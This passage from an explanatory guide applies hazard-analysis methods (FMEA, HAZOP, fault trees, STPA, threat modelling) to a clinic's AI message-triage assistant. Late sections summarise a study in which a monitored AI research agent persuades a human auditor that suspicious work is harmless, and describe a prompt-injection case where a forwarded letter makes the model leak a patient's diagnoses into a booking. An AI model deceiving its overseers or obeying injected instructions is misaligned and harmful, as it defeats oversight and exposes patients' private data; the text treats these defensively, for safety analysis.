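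That is encouraging for the clinic, which cannot look inside its model either. The 47 failure modes show that FMEA can produce plausible findings for such a system. But the researchers describe their work as a proof of concept, and they had no independent list of the system's hazards, so they could not measure what share of them FMEA finds.

A team can also apply FMEA to the process of building a model. *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025) proposes this for safety-critical industries, including healthcare. The *ML FMEA* template follows an eleven-step pipeline that starts with requesting and collecting data. The clinic did not train its model, but it could still ask what would happen if the practice manager changed a sentence in the instructions and nobody tested the result.

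*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) draws the causes to consider in an "AI-FMEA" from data, models, tools, people and organisations, attackers, and governance, and allows one cause to contribute to failures at several levels. If the nurse trusts the drafts too much, for example, she is more likely to miss any error in them, whatever its cause, which changes the detection score of many rows. An FMEA worksheet treats each row separately, so the team has to notice the connection.

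Getting developers to do this work is another problem. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 30 practitioners who manage the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. The interviews suggested that FMEA could give their work a useful structure but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace.

### HAZOP and its guide words

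HAZOP began in the chemical industry. A team follows the drawing of a plant from one section, or node, to the next. Each node has parameters such as flow, pressure and temperature, and the team combines these with guide words. "No" with "flow" means no flow, and "more" with "pressure" means too much pressure. The team works out the consequences of each deviation. If one could lead to an accident, the team looks for its causes and existing safeguards, and recommends changes where the safeguards are too weak. Teikari expects a study to take several weeks.

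Information flows through the clinic's assistant, so the guide words need new meanings. Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD), a relative of HAZOP for computer systems, has five guide words. Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) applied them to a robot that holds patients in position for a breast X-ray in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*. "Omission" means the robot does not act when it should, and "commission" means it acts when it should not. "Early" and "late" can refer to the clock or to the order of events. "Value" means the information or force is wrong.

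*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) goes further, with a study of an underwater vehicle that uses image recognition to find its dock. It analyses the whole vehicle, then the development of its model, then the model's internal structure. For the development process, "more" and "less" refer to amounts of data instead of water, and "part of" means an incomplete structure, definition or setting. The paper also adds guide words, including "perturbed" for data that an attacker has altered and "incapable" for data that people cannot label.

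The extra levels helped the team trace causes. At the vehicle level, one possible cause of a crash was that the model misclassified an object. The team could only investigate this by looking at how people had labelled the training images. The clinic cannot examine the labelling, but it can apply guide words to everything that enters and leaves the model.

| Guide word | Record extracts | Text that the connector sends to the model | Rating and draft |
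|---|---|---|---|
| No | The extract is empty | The message never reaches the model | The nurse gets no rating or draft |
| More | The extract includes irrelevant notes | A long medical history crowds out the instructions | The rating is too high |
| Less | Allergies are missing | The connector cuts off the end of a long message | The rating is too low |
| As well as | Another patient's data comes too | The patient's message contains instructions to the model | The draft adds a fact that is not in the record |
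| Other than | The extract comes from the wrong record | The connector uses an old set of instructions | The draft answers a different question |
| Late | The extract is out of date | The message arrives hours after the patient wrote it | The draft appears after the nurse has phoned the patient |

F1 appears again in this table, under "less". The table also suggests how L1, the leak of another patient's data, could happen, because "as well as" leads the technician to check the record extracts. He might find that a mother and daughter share a portal account and that the connector fetches both records.

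### Three findings from the clinic's HAZOP

Applying the guide word "late" to the medicines in the record extract gives finding F2, that the medication list is out of date when the assistant writes the draft. The connector reads an overnight copy of the patient record. At 10 a.m. a doctor stops a patient's blood pressure tablets because they make her dizzy. At noon the patient writes that she still feels dizzy, and the draft advises her to continue the tablets and drink more water. The nurse is supposed to be the safeguard, but her screen shows only the message, the rating and the draft, so she cannot check the draft against the medication list.

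Reading the list at the time of drafting would not fully solve this, because a doctor could change the list before the nurse approves the reply. The clinic therefore needs assurance that the list used for a draft matches the record at the time of approval. It can test this by changing a prescription in a dummy record between drafting and approval.

Applying the guide word "no" to the flow from the connector to the model gives finding F3, that the assistant produces no reply when the queue is full. On the Monday after a holiday, messages arrive faster than the model company's service accepts them, and the connector discards those that do not fit in its queue. Only rated messages appear on the nurse's screen, so she does not see that any are missing, and the patient's portal shows the message as sent. Every message needs to reach a nurse's list within a stated time, whether or not the assistant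 has processed it.

F3 occurs where the clinic's software connects to another company's service, and each side could easily leave it to the other. Turner recommends reviewing such a boundary twice, once from each side. The team asks what a flood of messages would do to the model's service when it examines the connector, and what a refusal would do to the connector when it examines the service.

Applying the guide words "as well as" to the draft gives finding F4, in which the draft states a dose that is not in the record. For example, a patient asks how much of her painkiller she can take. Her record names the drug but not the dose, and the model supplies one that is common in medical writing but too high for someone with her kidney disease, in a draft that looks normal.

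Engineers on a Korean project faced a similar difficulty with software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Teikari describes how their HAZOP considered sensor values above the range, below it, and within it but wrong. Software can reject an impossible reading by itself, but to recognise a plausible wrong one it needs something to compare it with. In the clinic, a simple program could compare the doses in each draft with the patient record and hold back any draft with a dose that does not match. The assurance need would be that no such draft reaches the nurse without a warning.

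### How much a HAZOP depends on the team

The clinic's nine flows and six guide words make 54 questions. Dividing the record extracts into diagnoses, medicines, allergies and visit notes would raise the total to 72. The Korean engineers had 20 questions for each of 19 software modules, or 380 in total, and these covered only their most serious hazards. Hawkins, in *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, cites a study of a system that keeps a car in the centre of its lane, in which applying seven guide words to 24 functions gave 113 hazardous malfunctions.

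In a long session, the team will sometimes wrongly dismiss a deviation. Turner analysed how reviews of this kind go wrong and found that an incorrect diagnosis can happen in more ways than any other type of error. A study may repeat some steps hundreds or thousands of times, so even a small error rate matters. If the clinic's team wrongly dismisses one deviation in 50, and its errors are independent, it has a 34% chance of getting through 54 questions without a mistake.

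*Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) points out that there is no systematic way to adapt HAZOP guide words to a new field, so the result depends on the analyst's expertise. Too many guide words produce an unmanageable number of deviations, and too few leave gaps. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) notes that the HAZOP standard has no guide words for the tasks of an automated vehicle. Hawkins describes one solution, which uses separate sets for perception, planning and action, but says there is still little guidance on adapting guide words for autonomous driving. Qi and colleagues warn that two experts may use different guide words for the same cause, which makes their findings hard to match.

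### Guide words for ethical hazards

A HAZOP team normally compares what a system might do with what its designers intended. That comparison would not reveal L3 (patients do not know that a machine drafted the replies they receive), because the clinic intended the replies to go out under a nurse's name.

In *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems*, Menon and Rainer (2025) propose EHAZOP, a HAZOP variant in which the team compares the system with what its users expect. "Late" means later than the user expects, and "less" means less than the user expects. The team applies these words to the system's functions, physical design and degree of autonomy, and turns each combination into a "what if" question. Menon and Rainer argue that the user's point of view matters because even the perception of bias can be a harm.

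In a test of EHAZOP, five people from ethics, safety, architecture and narrative analysis examined Ari, an assistive robot with a touch screen. The guide word "more" led them to loss of privacy, robot addiction and erosion of the user's confidence, and "opposite" led them to loss of trust and deception. The group ran out of time before covering every combination, but found hazards that the usual lists omit, including the erosion of confidence.

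Participants thought they would not have found some of the hazards without the method. No second group discussed the same robot without guide words, so much of the benefit may have come from the discussion itself. Participants considered the discussion after the guide words the most useful part.

At the clinic, applying the guide words "as well as" to who writes the replies would lead the team to L3, because patients expect a nurse to write to them and a machine takes part too. To use EHAZOP properly, however, the clinic needs to know what its patients expect, so it should invite some of them.

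### Do the deviations matter in practice?

Most published HAZOPs of learning systems list deviations without testing whether they cause trouble, but computer vision researchers have run such tests. *CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) applies guide words to the scenes that a vision program might have to interpret, instead of to the program's parts. With the parameter "number" and the location "light sources", for example, "no" means darkness and "more" can mean overexposure or too few shadows. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report that nine experts produced more than 900 entries in a year.

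The researchers then looked for these hazards in standard sets of test images and ran six programs that estimate depth from pairs of pictures. The programs performed clearly worse on the listed hazards than on average. In a later study of nine programs, *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel and colleagues, 2017), the images with hazards again tended to be the difficult ones.

This is good evidence that a HAZOP can predict where a learned model will perform poorly, even if the team knows nothing about how the model works internally. It doesn't show how complete the list is, because the researchers tested only entries on the list, which would not include a hazard that all nine experts had overlooked. The list has continued to grow, and *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* (Zendel, 2023) gives a total of over 1,000 entries.

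The clinic could apply guide words to patients' messages in the same way. "Less" could describe a patient who understates her symptoms, "as well as" a message that mentions chest pain after three paragraphs about a repeat prescription, and "other than" a message from a daughter writing on her father's behalf or from a patient writing in a second language. L2 is the suspicion that ratings are worse for patients writing in a second language. The team can write test messages for each case, have clinicians rate them, and compare the assistant's ratings with theirs. This would make F1 much more useful, because the clinic would learn which urgent messages the assistant tends to miss.

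### The structured what-if technique

SWIFT is similar to FMEA and HAZOP but quicker. The facilitator chooses a larger piece of the system, such as everything that happens between a patient's message and the reply, and prepares a short list of prompts such as timing, people, equipment, information and outside events. Team members suggest questions that begin with "what if" or "how could". The facilitator groups the questions, and for each one the team discusses causes, consequences, existing safeguards and further action. At the end, the team goes over the prompts again to check for missed topics.

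The clinic could do this in an afternoon. Someone would almost certainly ask, "What if the model company's service is down on a Monday morning?", which leads to F3. Someone would naturally also ask, "What if the nurse is on holiday?", which FMEA and HAZOP might not raise because the nurse's absence is not a failure of any part of the software. The team would probably miss F2, though, because few people would think to ask how old the connector's copy of the medication list is, whereas HAZOP requires the team to consider "late" for every flow.

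SWIFT is therefore a sensible choice for a low-risk system, or for a first look at a design that will soon change. It relies more on its participants than HAZOP does, so it works better with a team that has wide experience of similar systems.

### Where part-by-part methods fail

An FMEA of a pump can draw on decades of experience with worn seals and seized bearings. Teikari explains that engineers know hardware failure modes fairly well from operating experience and manufacturers' instructions, but software failure modes are generally unknown. A software FMEA therefore usually has to stop at the level of functions. The clinic's team can write that the model may rate an urgent message too low, but cannot list the internal faults that would cause this.

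*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) points out that a learned component's output can be wrong even if its developers followed a reliable process throughout. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* reduces the causes of a faulty prediction to hardware failure, an unstable model and improper input. None of these fits well if the assistant gives a wrong rating to a patient's understated message about chest pain. The message is not improper input, because the clinic bought the assistant to handle messages like it, and the model may be stable, giving the same wrong rating every time. The cause column for F1 will therefore remain vague, and the clinic will have to rely on tests.

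Qi and colleagues tried to fill this gap by treating the layers of a neural network, or blocks of layers, as nodes. For a block that extracts features from an image, they recorded deviations such as "wrong extracting", with causes such as unsuitable settings. This may help the developers of a small vision model, but the clinic would not learn from it which patients' messages are at risk, even if the model company let the clinic inspect the model.

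The other weakness is that a system can do harm while meeting its specification, which is why Khlaaf studies hazards rather than breakdowns. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) traces HAZOP to a theory in which deviations from design or operating intentions cause the risk events. Whether F2 counts as a deviation depends on how the team states the intention. If the connector's job is to "send the medication list", it has done its job and an FMEA would find no failure, but if its job is to send the current list, the same event is a deviation.

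Stefanakos and colleagues found that many of the mammography robot's hazards came from bad timing, premature actions and people misreading the robot's state, not from broken components. SHARD includes guide words for timing, so it can reveal some of these hazards. But Rismani and colleagues point out that when analysts divide a system into parts, they have to imagine for themselves how the parts might interact. At the clinic, the receptionist and the assistant can make bookings that are each correct but conflict with each other. An FMEA worksheet would include this conflict only if someone had already thought of it. For this reason, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from losses and the control of the whole system instead of from its parts.

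## Working back from losses: fault trees and STPA

A team can also start with an outcome it wants to prevent and work backwards to its possible causes. Fault tree analysis does this for one bad event at a time and diagrams the combinations of causes that could produce it. STPA covers several losses at once and looks for the decisions and commands, by people or machines, that would let them happen.

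### Fault trees

A fault tree starts with the top event, the thing that must not happen. The team writes its immediate causes underneath and joins them with a gate. An OR gate means that any one of the causes is enough to produce the event above it, and an AND gate means that all of them have to occur. The team then breaks down each cause in the same way until it reaches basic events, which it doesn't break down further. It also has to decide what to leave out of the tree. Teikari gives the example of an analyst who unwisely assumes that a nuclear plant always has outside power and would therefore ignore any accident that begins with losing it.

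Suppose the clinic chooses the top event "a patient acts on a wrong dose" and, because of finding F4 (a dose that is not in the record), has installed the program that checks each draft's doses against the record. The tree starts with an AND gate because four things must now go wrong together: the draft states a wrong dose, the dose checker lets it through, the nurse approves it, and the patient follows it. Under "the draft states a wrong dose" there is an OR gate, because the model can make up a dose or the medication list can be out of date (finding F2). The probabilities below are invented, and each applies to one reply that mentions a dose.

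| Basic event | Assumed probability |
|---|---|
| M: the model makes up a wrong dose | 1 in 50 |
| O: the medication list is old, and the draft repeats an old dose | 1 in 200 |
| C: the checker does not flag the wrong dose | 1 in 50 |
| A: the nurse approves the draft without correcting the dose | 1 in 5 |
| T: the patient takes the dose | 1 in 2 |

A minimal cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event, but would not if any one of them were removed. The clinic's tree has two, {M, C, A, T} and {O, C, A, T}. The number grows quickly with the size of the tree. In Teikari's example, two pumps supply a tank and either pump is sufficient. Each pump can fail in four ways, which gives 16 minimal cut sets.

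Minimal cut sets are useful even without numbers. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends using them to decide which weaknesses to quantify and reduce first. At the clinic, the nurse's approval is in both sets, so improving her check would help regardless of where the wrong dose came from.

If the basic events are independent, the probability of a cut set is the product of its members' probabilities. The set that starts with M has a probability of 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.00004, and the set that starts with O has 0.00001. Their sum, 0.00005, is very slightly too high because it counts drafts with both faults twice. If the clinic sends 10,000 replies a year that mention a dose, it can expect a patient to act on a wrong dose about once every two years.

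Teikari leaves probabilities out of fault trees for ordinary software because a program is either right or wrong, and engineers would fix any error they knew about. The clinic cannot fix its language model, but it can count how often the model makes up a dose in a large sample of drafts. A probability for M therefore makes sense, as long as the sampled drafts answer messages like those patients send.

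### A shared cause

The estimate of one case every two years is wrong if the technician built the dose checker to read the connector's overnight copy of the record. If a doctor has halved a patient's dose since the copy was made, the draft gives the old dose, and the checker compares it with the same old list and finds a match. The checker therefore fails every time the list is out of date, so O, A and T together are sufficient.

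The probability of this smaller set is 0.005 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.0005. Adding the other set gives 0.00054, or about five cases a year instead of one every two years. The old medication list, which seemed to cause a fifth of the cases, causes more than nine in ten. Nothing about the individual parts has changed, and a test of the checker with made-up doses would still show that it catches 49 out of 50. The clinic can remove the shared cause by having the checker read the live record.

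In *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe a similar problem with the batteries of the Boeing 787. The manufacturer had calculated that a battery cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft had a system for removing smoke, but the battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered it.

Touzet and colleagues observe that published attempts to quantify AI risks tend to overlook dependencies of this kind. A simple precaution is to check every AND gate for a single cause that could produce all its inputs. At the clinic, possible common causes include an old copy of the record and a very busy Monday, when the nurse reads less carefully and a patient who cannot get through by phone relies on the written reply.

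### The bow tie

An event tree runs in the opposite direction from a fault tree. It starts with one event and branches forward, usually according to whether each safeguard works, until every branch ends in an outcome. A bow tie diagram joins the two trees around a critical event, with the causes on the left, the consequences on the right, and the barriers marked on both sides.

The clinic's critical event could be "a reply with a wrong dose reaches a patient". On the left are the model, the old list, the checker and the nurse. With the shared cause in place, the assumed numbers give about 11 such replies a year. On the right, the patient may notice that the dose differs from the label on the box, or the clinic may discover its mistake and phone her in time. Otherwise she takes the dose and may feel dizzy for a day or end up in hospital.

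Drawing the right side would show the clinic that it has almost no barriers there. If a nurse finds a wrong dose in a reply from last week, she can phone that patient, but she can't identify other patients who received the same mistake. The clinic therefore needs to show that it can trace and contact everyone affected by a faulty reply.

Bow ties and fault trees both require someone to name the central event first. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, set aside fault trees, event trees and bow ties for their study of AI agents inside a company. They argue that these methods trace accidents to failures of parts and assume a clear triggering event, which may not exist when people lose control gradually. The clinic has a similar problem on a smaller scale, because its unanswered messages pile up a little every day.

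### Losses, hazards and constraints in STPA

Leveson developed STPA from the idea that accidents happen when a system does not adequately control its own behaviour. In a diagram by Thomas (2024), a controller sends control actions to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller can be a person, a program or an organisation. It has a process model, which is its beliefs about the process, and a control algorithm, which is how it decides what to do.

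Leveson and Thomas illustrate this with the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown, which it detected with very sensitive sensors in the legs. Unfolding the legs produced false signals. Although no component had failed, the software treated these signals as a touchdown and stopped the engines 40 metres above the ground.

STPA has four steps. In the first, the team lists losses, meaning anything stakeholders find unacceptable, and then the system hazards that would lead to those losses under worst-case conditions. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards and leaving out individual components, because a team that writes "the model rates a message too low" will overlook other reasons the message could be delayed. The team then turns each hazard into a constraint by stating its opposite, and can add what should happen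 if the constraint is violated.

| System hazard | Possible loss | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| An urgent message waits longer than clinicians consider safe | Death or injury | No urgent message waits that long; if one does, a nurse finds out in time to act |
| A patient has advice from the clinic that does not fit her current treatment | Death or injury | Advice matches the current record; if it does not, the clinic contacts the patient |
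| Someone else can read a patient's health information | Loss of privacy | Only the patient and her carers can read it; if others can, the clinic stops the leak and tells her |
| Patients' messages go unanswered | Injury; loss of access to care | Every message gets an answer within a set time; if not, the clinic adds staff |
| Patients believe that a nurse wrote what a machine drafted | Loss of trust | Patients know how the clinic writes its replies |

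A constraint becomes an assurance need when the clinic adds a limit that it can test. The last row, which comes from finding L3, shows that losses need not be physical. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) found that the usual safety losses were too narrow for AI systems. They added performance losses, such as wasted time, and sociotechnical losses, such as loss of privacy or diversity. Their adaptation of STPA is called Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE).

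### The clinic's control structure

In the second step, the team draws the control structure, placing the controllers with the most authority at the top. Control actions run down the diagram and feedback runs up. The clinic's medical director is at the top, above the practice manager, the nurses, the doctors and the receptionist. The assistant is below them, and the care of the patients who write in is at the bottom. The model company sits to one side, because it changes the assistant but takes no orders from the clinic.

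| Controller | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Medical director | Sets the nurses' hours; suspends the assistant | Complaints; a monthly figure for average reply time |
| Practice manager | Writes the assistant's instructions; tests the assistant | Remarks from the nurses |
| Nurse | Approves a draft; changes a rating; escalates a message to a doctor | Message, rating and draft; the patient's later messages |
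| Doctor | Changes a prescription | Examination; patient record |
| Receptionist | Books an appointment | Calendar; telephone calls |
| Assistant | Rates and orders messages; books an appointment | Free slots in the calendar |
| Model company | Replaces the model | Usage figures |

This table shows who decides what and how they know whether it worked, while the earlier table of data flows shows what passes between the parts. Several cells in the last column contain little information. The assistant receives no information about which of its ratings a nurse has changed, and the model company receives none about patients.

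The receptionist and the assistant both control the calendar. The receptionist keeps the last slot of the morning free for emergencies but doesn't mark it as reserved, so the assistant books a routine check in it. A patient with a fever then has to wait until the afternoon. The diagram shows no line between the two controllers, which gives the team a reason to ask how they coordinate.

The assistant is a controller in this analysis, though the clinic thinks of it as a helper, because it sets the order in which a nurse sees messages. On a busy day, that order determines which messages she sees at all. Rismani and colleagues faced the same question with a warning system for infections in premature babies. They drew it as a controller because it constrains doctors' decisions when a hospital requires them to use its alerts.

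### Unsafe control actions

In the third step, the team looks for situations in which each control action could lead to a hazard. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) lists four possibilities: the controller does not give the control action, gives it wrongly, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for the wrong duration. The clinic's 12 control actions therefore lead to 48 questions, 16 of which are in the table.

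| Control action | Not given | Given wrongly | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse approves a draft | The patient gets no answer | **S1:** she approves drafts unread because most are right | She approves it after a doctor has changed the prescription | Does not apply |
| Nurse escalates a message to a doctor | **S2:** an urgent message is not escalated | She escalates so many trivial messages that the doctors stop looking | She escalates it after the doctors have gone home | She stops trying after one unanswered call |
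| Medical director adds nurses' hours | **S3:** nobody sees a growing backlog, so nobody adds hours | He takes a nurse off the telephones when more patients are phoning | He adds them weeks after the backlog began | He withdraws them before the backlog has gone |
| Practice manager tests the assistant | **S4:** the supplier updates the model and nobody retests | She uses no messages from second-language writers | She tests a new version after it has rated patients' messages for a month | She stops after 50 urgent messages, too few to show a low miss rate |

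Mylius records only which hazards each unsafe control action could lead to, and leaves causes and mitigations to the next step. The team does not yet ask whether a nurse would really act this way or whether a safeguard already exists. This keeps anyone from dismissing S1 too early because "our nurses always read the drafts".

### Four findings and their loss scenarios

A loss scenario explains why an unsafe control action might occur, or why a correct one might have no effect. The controller may have a false belief, missing feedback, a poor decision rule, or too little authority. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for these scenarios, partly because newcomers get stuck at this step and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

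**S1** starts with the nurse's mostly true belief that the next draft will be good, because she has seen hundreds of good ones. If checking a draft against the record takes three minutes, checking 200 drafts a day takes ten hours, shared between two nurses who also have to phone patients. When she approves a bad draft, she gets no feedback that would correct her belief.

The fault tree can show what this does to the clinic's risk. Suppose the model company releases a better model, which makes up a wrong dose once in 200 drafts instead of once in 50. The nurse notices the improvement and reads less, so she approves four out of five wrong doses instead of one in five. The two changes cancel out for doses the model makes up. But the better model doesn't reduce errors from old medication lists, and the nurse now misses four times as many of those. With the checker still reading the old list,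 the expected number of patients who act on a wrong dose rises from about five a year to about 20. A fault tree with fixed probabilities would have shown the new model as a small improvement.

Reading every draft would not fully solve the problem either. Carlucci and colleagues point out that when an AI coding agent submits code with an explanation, a reviewer who reads the explanation tends to confirm it instead of judging the code independently, even without time pressure. The nurse sees the assistant's rating and draft beside the patient's words, so she may be influenced in the same way. The clinic therefore needs assurance that nurses catch at least a stated share of faulty drafts. It can measure that share by planting faulty drafts for dummy patients among the real ones.

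**S2** is broader than F1, in which the assistant rates an urgent message as routine. A wrong rating is one reason nobody might escalate a message, but this can also happen when the rating is right. The nurse may believe that an "urgent" label alerts the doctor automatically, while the doctor waits for the nurse to phone. Or the nurse may phone while the doctor is with a patient, and neither tries again. Tests of the assistant's ratings would not detect either problem. The clinic needs to show that a clinician contacts the sender of every urgent message within a stated time, and testing this means following a message through to that contact.

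Nothing breaks at any point in **S3**. Suppose patients send 200 messages a day and the nurses answer 190, starting with the most urgent. After 40 working days, 400 messages are waiting, all rated routine, including any urgent ones that the assistant has misrated. The medical director's monthly average reply time still looks good because it includes only answered messages.

Rismani and colleagues found that missing feedback was a common cause across their case studies, for example between the people who collect a dataset and those who later train a model on it. Carlucci and colleagues found that late feedback can be as bad as none. If the director relied on patients' complaints, he might learn of the backlog weeks after it began. He needs to see the number and age of unanswered messages every day, and the clinic has to show that he acts when they pass a limit.

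**S4** begins outside the clinic, when the model company replaces the model overnight. The ratings keep arriving in the same format, and the practice manager still relies on her tests from March. The nurses' experience is also out of date. They learned to double-check doses for patients with kidney disease, but the new model might handle those well and make mistakes with children's doses instead.

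According to Rismani and colleagues, conventional STPA does not usually consider this kind of scenario, because engineers apply it to systems with fixed capabilities. With AI, updates, retraining or new uses can outpace the safeguards. Carlucci and colleagues add that safeguards usually weaken gradually, whereas replacing a model opens the gap between system and safeguards at once. The clinic needs to get advance notice of each new version, repeat its tests before that version rates real messages, and give someone the authority to suspend the assistant if the tests fail. That authority is easy to forget; in AI developers' published safety frameworks, Carlucci and colleagues found a named controller who could widen a model's deployment but none who could narrow it.

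### What published studies of AI found

Mylius analysed a published scenario in which an AI company uses an AI agent for research without knowing whether it can trust the agent. Other models and a human auditor watch for attempts to send code outside the company. Mylius did the work during a 2025 fellowship, with a supervisor and expert reviewers, and studied documents rather than a running system. He chose one of 18 hazards and worked out loss scenarios for four unsafe control actions.

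Among the resulting causes, a software bug could leave the agent's memory intact after a reset, with no check that the reset had worked. The agent could also persuade the auditor that suspicious work was harmless. Security staff could detect a leak but lack the authority to stop the agent while managers wanted the research finished. The last two causes depend on relations between people as well as on technology, so testing the agent alone would not reveal them.

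Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that an unstructured analysis may miss. His evidence is modest, because he compared his results with a safety argument that its authors did not intend to be exhaustive, and no second team spent the same time brainstorming about the scenario. He also says that other systematic methods might have produced similar results, and he recommends a trial with information from the developers of a real system.

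The PHASE study covers three real kinds of system. The first is the infection warning system, which uses linear regression and was under development in the Netherlands. The second is a Canadian project to adjust insulin doses automatically with reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its actions. The third is image generators used to make storyboards for videos. Rismani carried out all three analyses, and her co-authors reviewed them. For the insulin system she met two researchers every month for eight months, and for the image generators she held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. She drew three control diagrams for each system and checked the hazards with experts and against the literature.

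The clearest result is that a doctor could trust the warning system's alert too much, or misread it, and make the wrong diagnosis even if an audit had found the model's accuracy and fairness acceptable. Rismani and colleagues argue that this hazard only becomes visible when someone studies the data, the model and the doctor together. This is a convincing argument about audits of components, but less convincing evidence for using STPA over an interview, because an experienced doctor might well have named the danger if asked.

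Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that three cases cannot represent all of AI and that the work takes time and expertise. They also acknowledge that control and feedback describe some human relationships poorly, such as two colleagues reaching a decision together. This could apply to the clinic's two nurses, who often discuss a difficult message before either acts.

### Drawing, length and ranking

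An STPA's results depend heavily on how the team draws the control structure. If the clinic's team had left out the model company because it is not part of the clinic, nobody would have asked what happens when the company replaces the model, and S4 would be missing. If the team had left out the receptionist, it would have missed the conflict over the morning slot. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to produce different structures and hazards from the same sources, and present their findings as one defensible application of the method.

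They regard this as normal for a qualitative method, since the diagram at least makes the analysts' judgements visible. That is a fair defence, because a reviewer can look at the clinic's diagram and notice that the model company is missing, which nobody could do with a conversation. But the diagram only helps if someone does look. Rismani and colleagues suggest having several analysts, preferably with different backgrounds, compare their lists. At the clinic, a nurse and the technician could each draw the structure alone before discussing it, and they would probably disagree about who is in charge of the calendar.

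The output is also long. If 36 of the clinic's 48 questions reveal an unsafe control action and each action has three plausible scenarios, the team has 108 scenarios to write and review. Mylius suggests starting with one loss and developing only the unsafe control actions that could lead to it, which makes the work manageable but leaves the other losses for later. In a Google pilot he cites, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects that would likely have caused at least four major incidents. Google had staff who understood its systems in detail, so a small clinic should not expect the same results.

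The four steps don't rank the 108 scenarios, so the clinic still has to decide which to deal with first. Leveson and Thomas argue that ranking is easy, because the team can trace every result to one or more losses and rank the losses. This separates dangers to patients from inconveniences, but S1, S2, S3 and S4 can all lead to a death, so they would rank equally. In a 2023 report on STPA by the Finnish research centre VTT, prioritising the results is an extension to the four steps. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their findings, because they had no data on how often the events occur, and severity and likelihood ratings would have looked more precise than they were.

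The clinic is better placed, since it can count its unanswered messages in a minute and plant faulty drafts within a week. From the results, it would learn whether S3 is already happening and how bad S1 is. For S4, it can ask the model company how often it releases new versions.

Language models may reduce the labour. Carlucci and colleagues used one instance of a model to generate candidate loss scenarios for each unsafe control action and another to group them, and they warn that this can skew which scenarios people consider. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) identifies cost as the main obstacle to wider use of STPA, and applies the method to a tool that uses a language model to carry out STPA. The hazards include unlogged calls to the model, instructions that change between runs, a report that goes out while errors remain, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. The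 clinic's team could also stop reading carefully if a model drafted 108 plausible scenarios in a minute, just as the nurse could with the assistant's output.

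## Attackers and live tests: threat modelling and red teaming

The clinic's HAZOP team noted that a patient's message could contain instructions to the model, but it did not ask who would write such a message or what they would gain. Threat modelling starts with those questions and searches systematically for what an attacker could want from a system and how they could get it. Like the methods so far, it works mainly from descriptions of the system, and no description of a learned model covers everything the model will do. Red teaming therefore uses people or programs to try to make the running system fail.

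Khlaaf distinguishes safety work, which aims to stop a system from harming its surroundings, from security work, which aims to protect the system from its often hostile surroundings. She concludes that threat modelling may suit the harms of machine learning models less well than safety analysis does. The clinic's assistant might rate chest pain as routine even if no outsider could attack it, so a threat model cannot replace the earlier methods. It can add the hazards that somebody would cause on purpose.

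### A threat model of the clinic's assistant

Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* has a team start by identifying the system's uses and its assets, meaning anything of value that needs protection. The team then draws the data flows and marks the trust boundaries, where data passes between parts that deserve different levels of trust. Next, it looks for threats and plans what to do about them. Microsoft suggests a session of at least two hours, with the first spent agreeing on how the system works. It recommends including developers, product owners, security analysts and people who are good at breaking software. The clinic sends its technician, the practice manager and a nurse, and hires a security consultant for the afternoon.

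The obvious assets are the patient records and the passwords. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* adds less tangible ones, such as users' safety and their trust in the system's output. The nurse adds the morning's free appointments and her own time, which a security consultant might not think of.

An attacker could enter through a patient's message, the practice manager's instructions, the patient record or a new version of the model. The clinic's diagram needs a second trust boundary inside the connector, as well as the usual main one at the portal, where patients log in. The login only establishes who sent a message, and the connector then joins that message, the record extracts and the clinic's instructions into one text. Microsoft explains in its advice on AI systems that a language model can act on untrusted input as an instruction, whereas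 ordinary software treats it as data.

For each element of the diagram, the team asks whether any of six kinds of threat applies. Their initials spell STRIDE.

| Threat | Meaning | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Claiming a false identity | A former partner who still knows a patient's password writes as her |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | An outsider edits the assistant's instructions |
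| Repudiation | Doing something and then denying it | A patient denies asking for an appointment, and the clinic has no copy of the request |
| Information disclosure | Leaking data to people who should not have it | A relative learns a patient's diagnosis |
| Denial of service | Overloading or crashing the system | Someone floods the portal until the connector discards messages |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights that the attacker should not have | A sender gets the assistant to book a slot that only the receptionist may give out |

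The fifth row repeats finding F3, the full queue, this time with a deliberate cause. The queue fills by chance after a holiday, but an attacker can fill it on any day.

### A forwarded document

Finding T1 comes from asking about information disclosure on the flow from the model to the calendar. Some patients let a relative write for them. Suppose a patient's brother can send messages for her but can't see her record, and he wants to know about a diagnosis she has kept from him. He forwards a document that looks like a specialist's letter but contains instructions to the model. The model follows them and copies her diagnoses into the reason for an appointment request. Nobody approves bookings, so he immediately receives a confirmation that repeats the reason.

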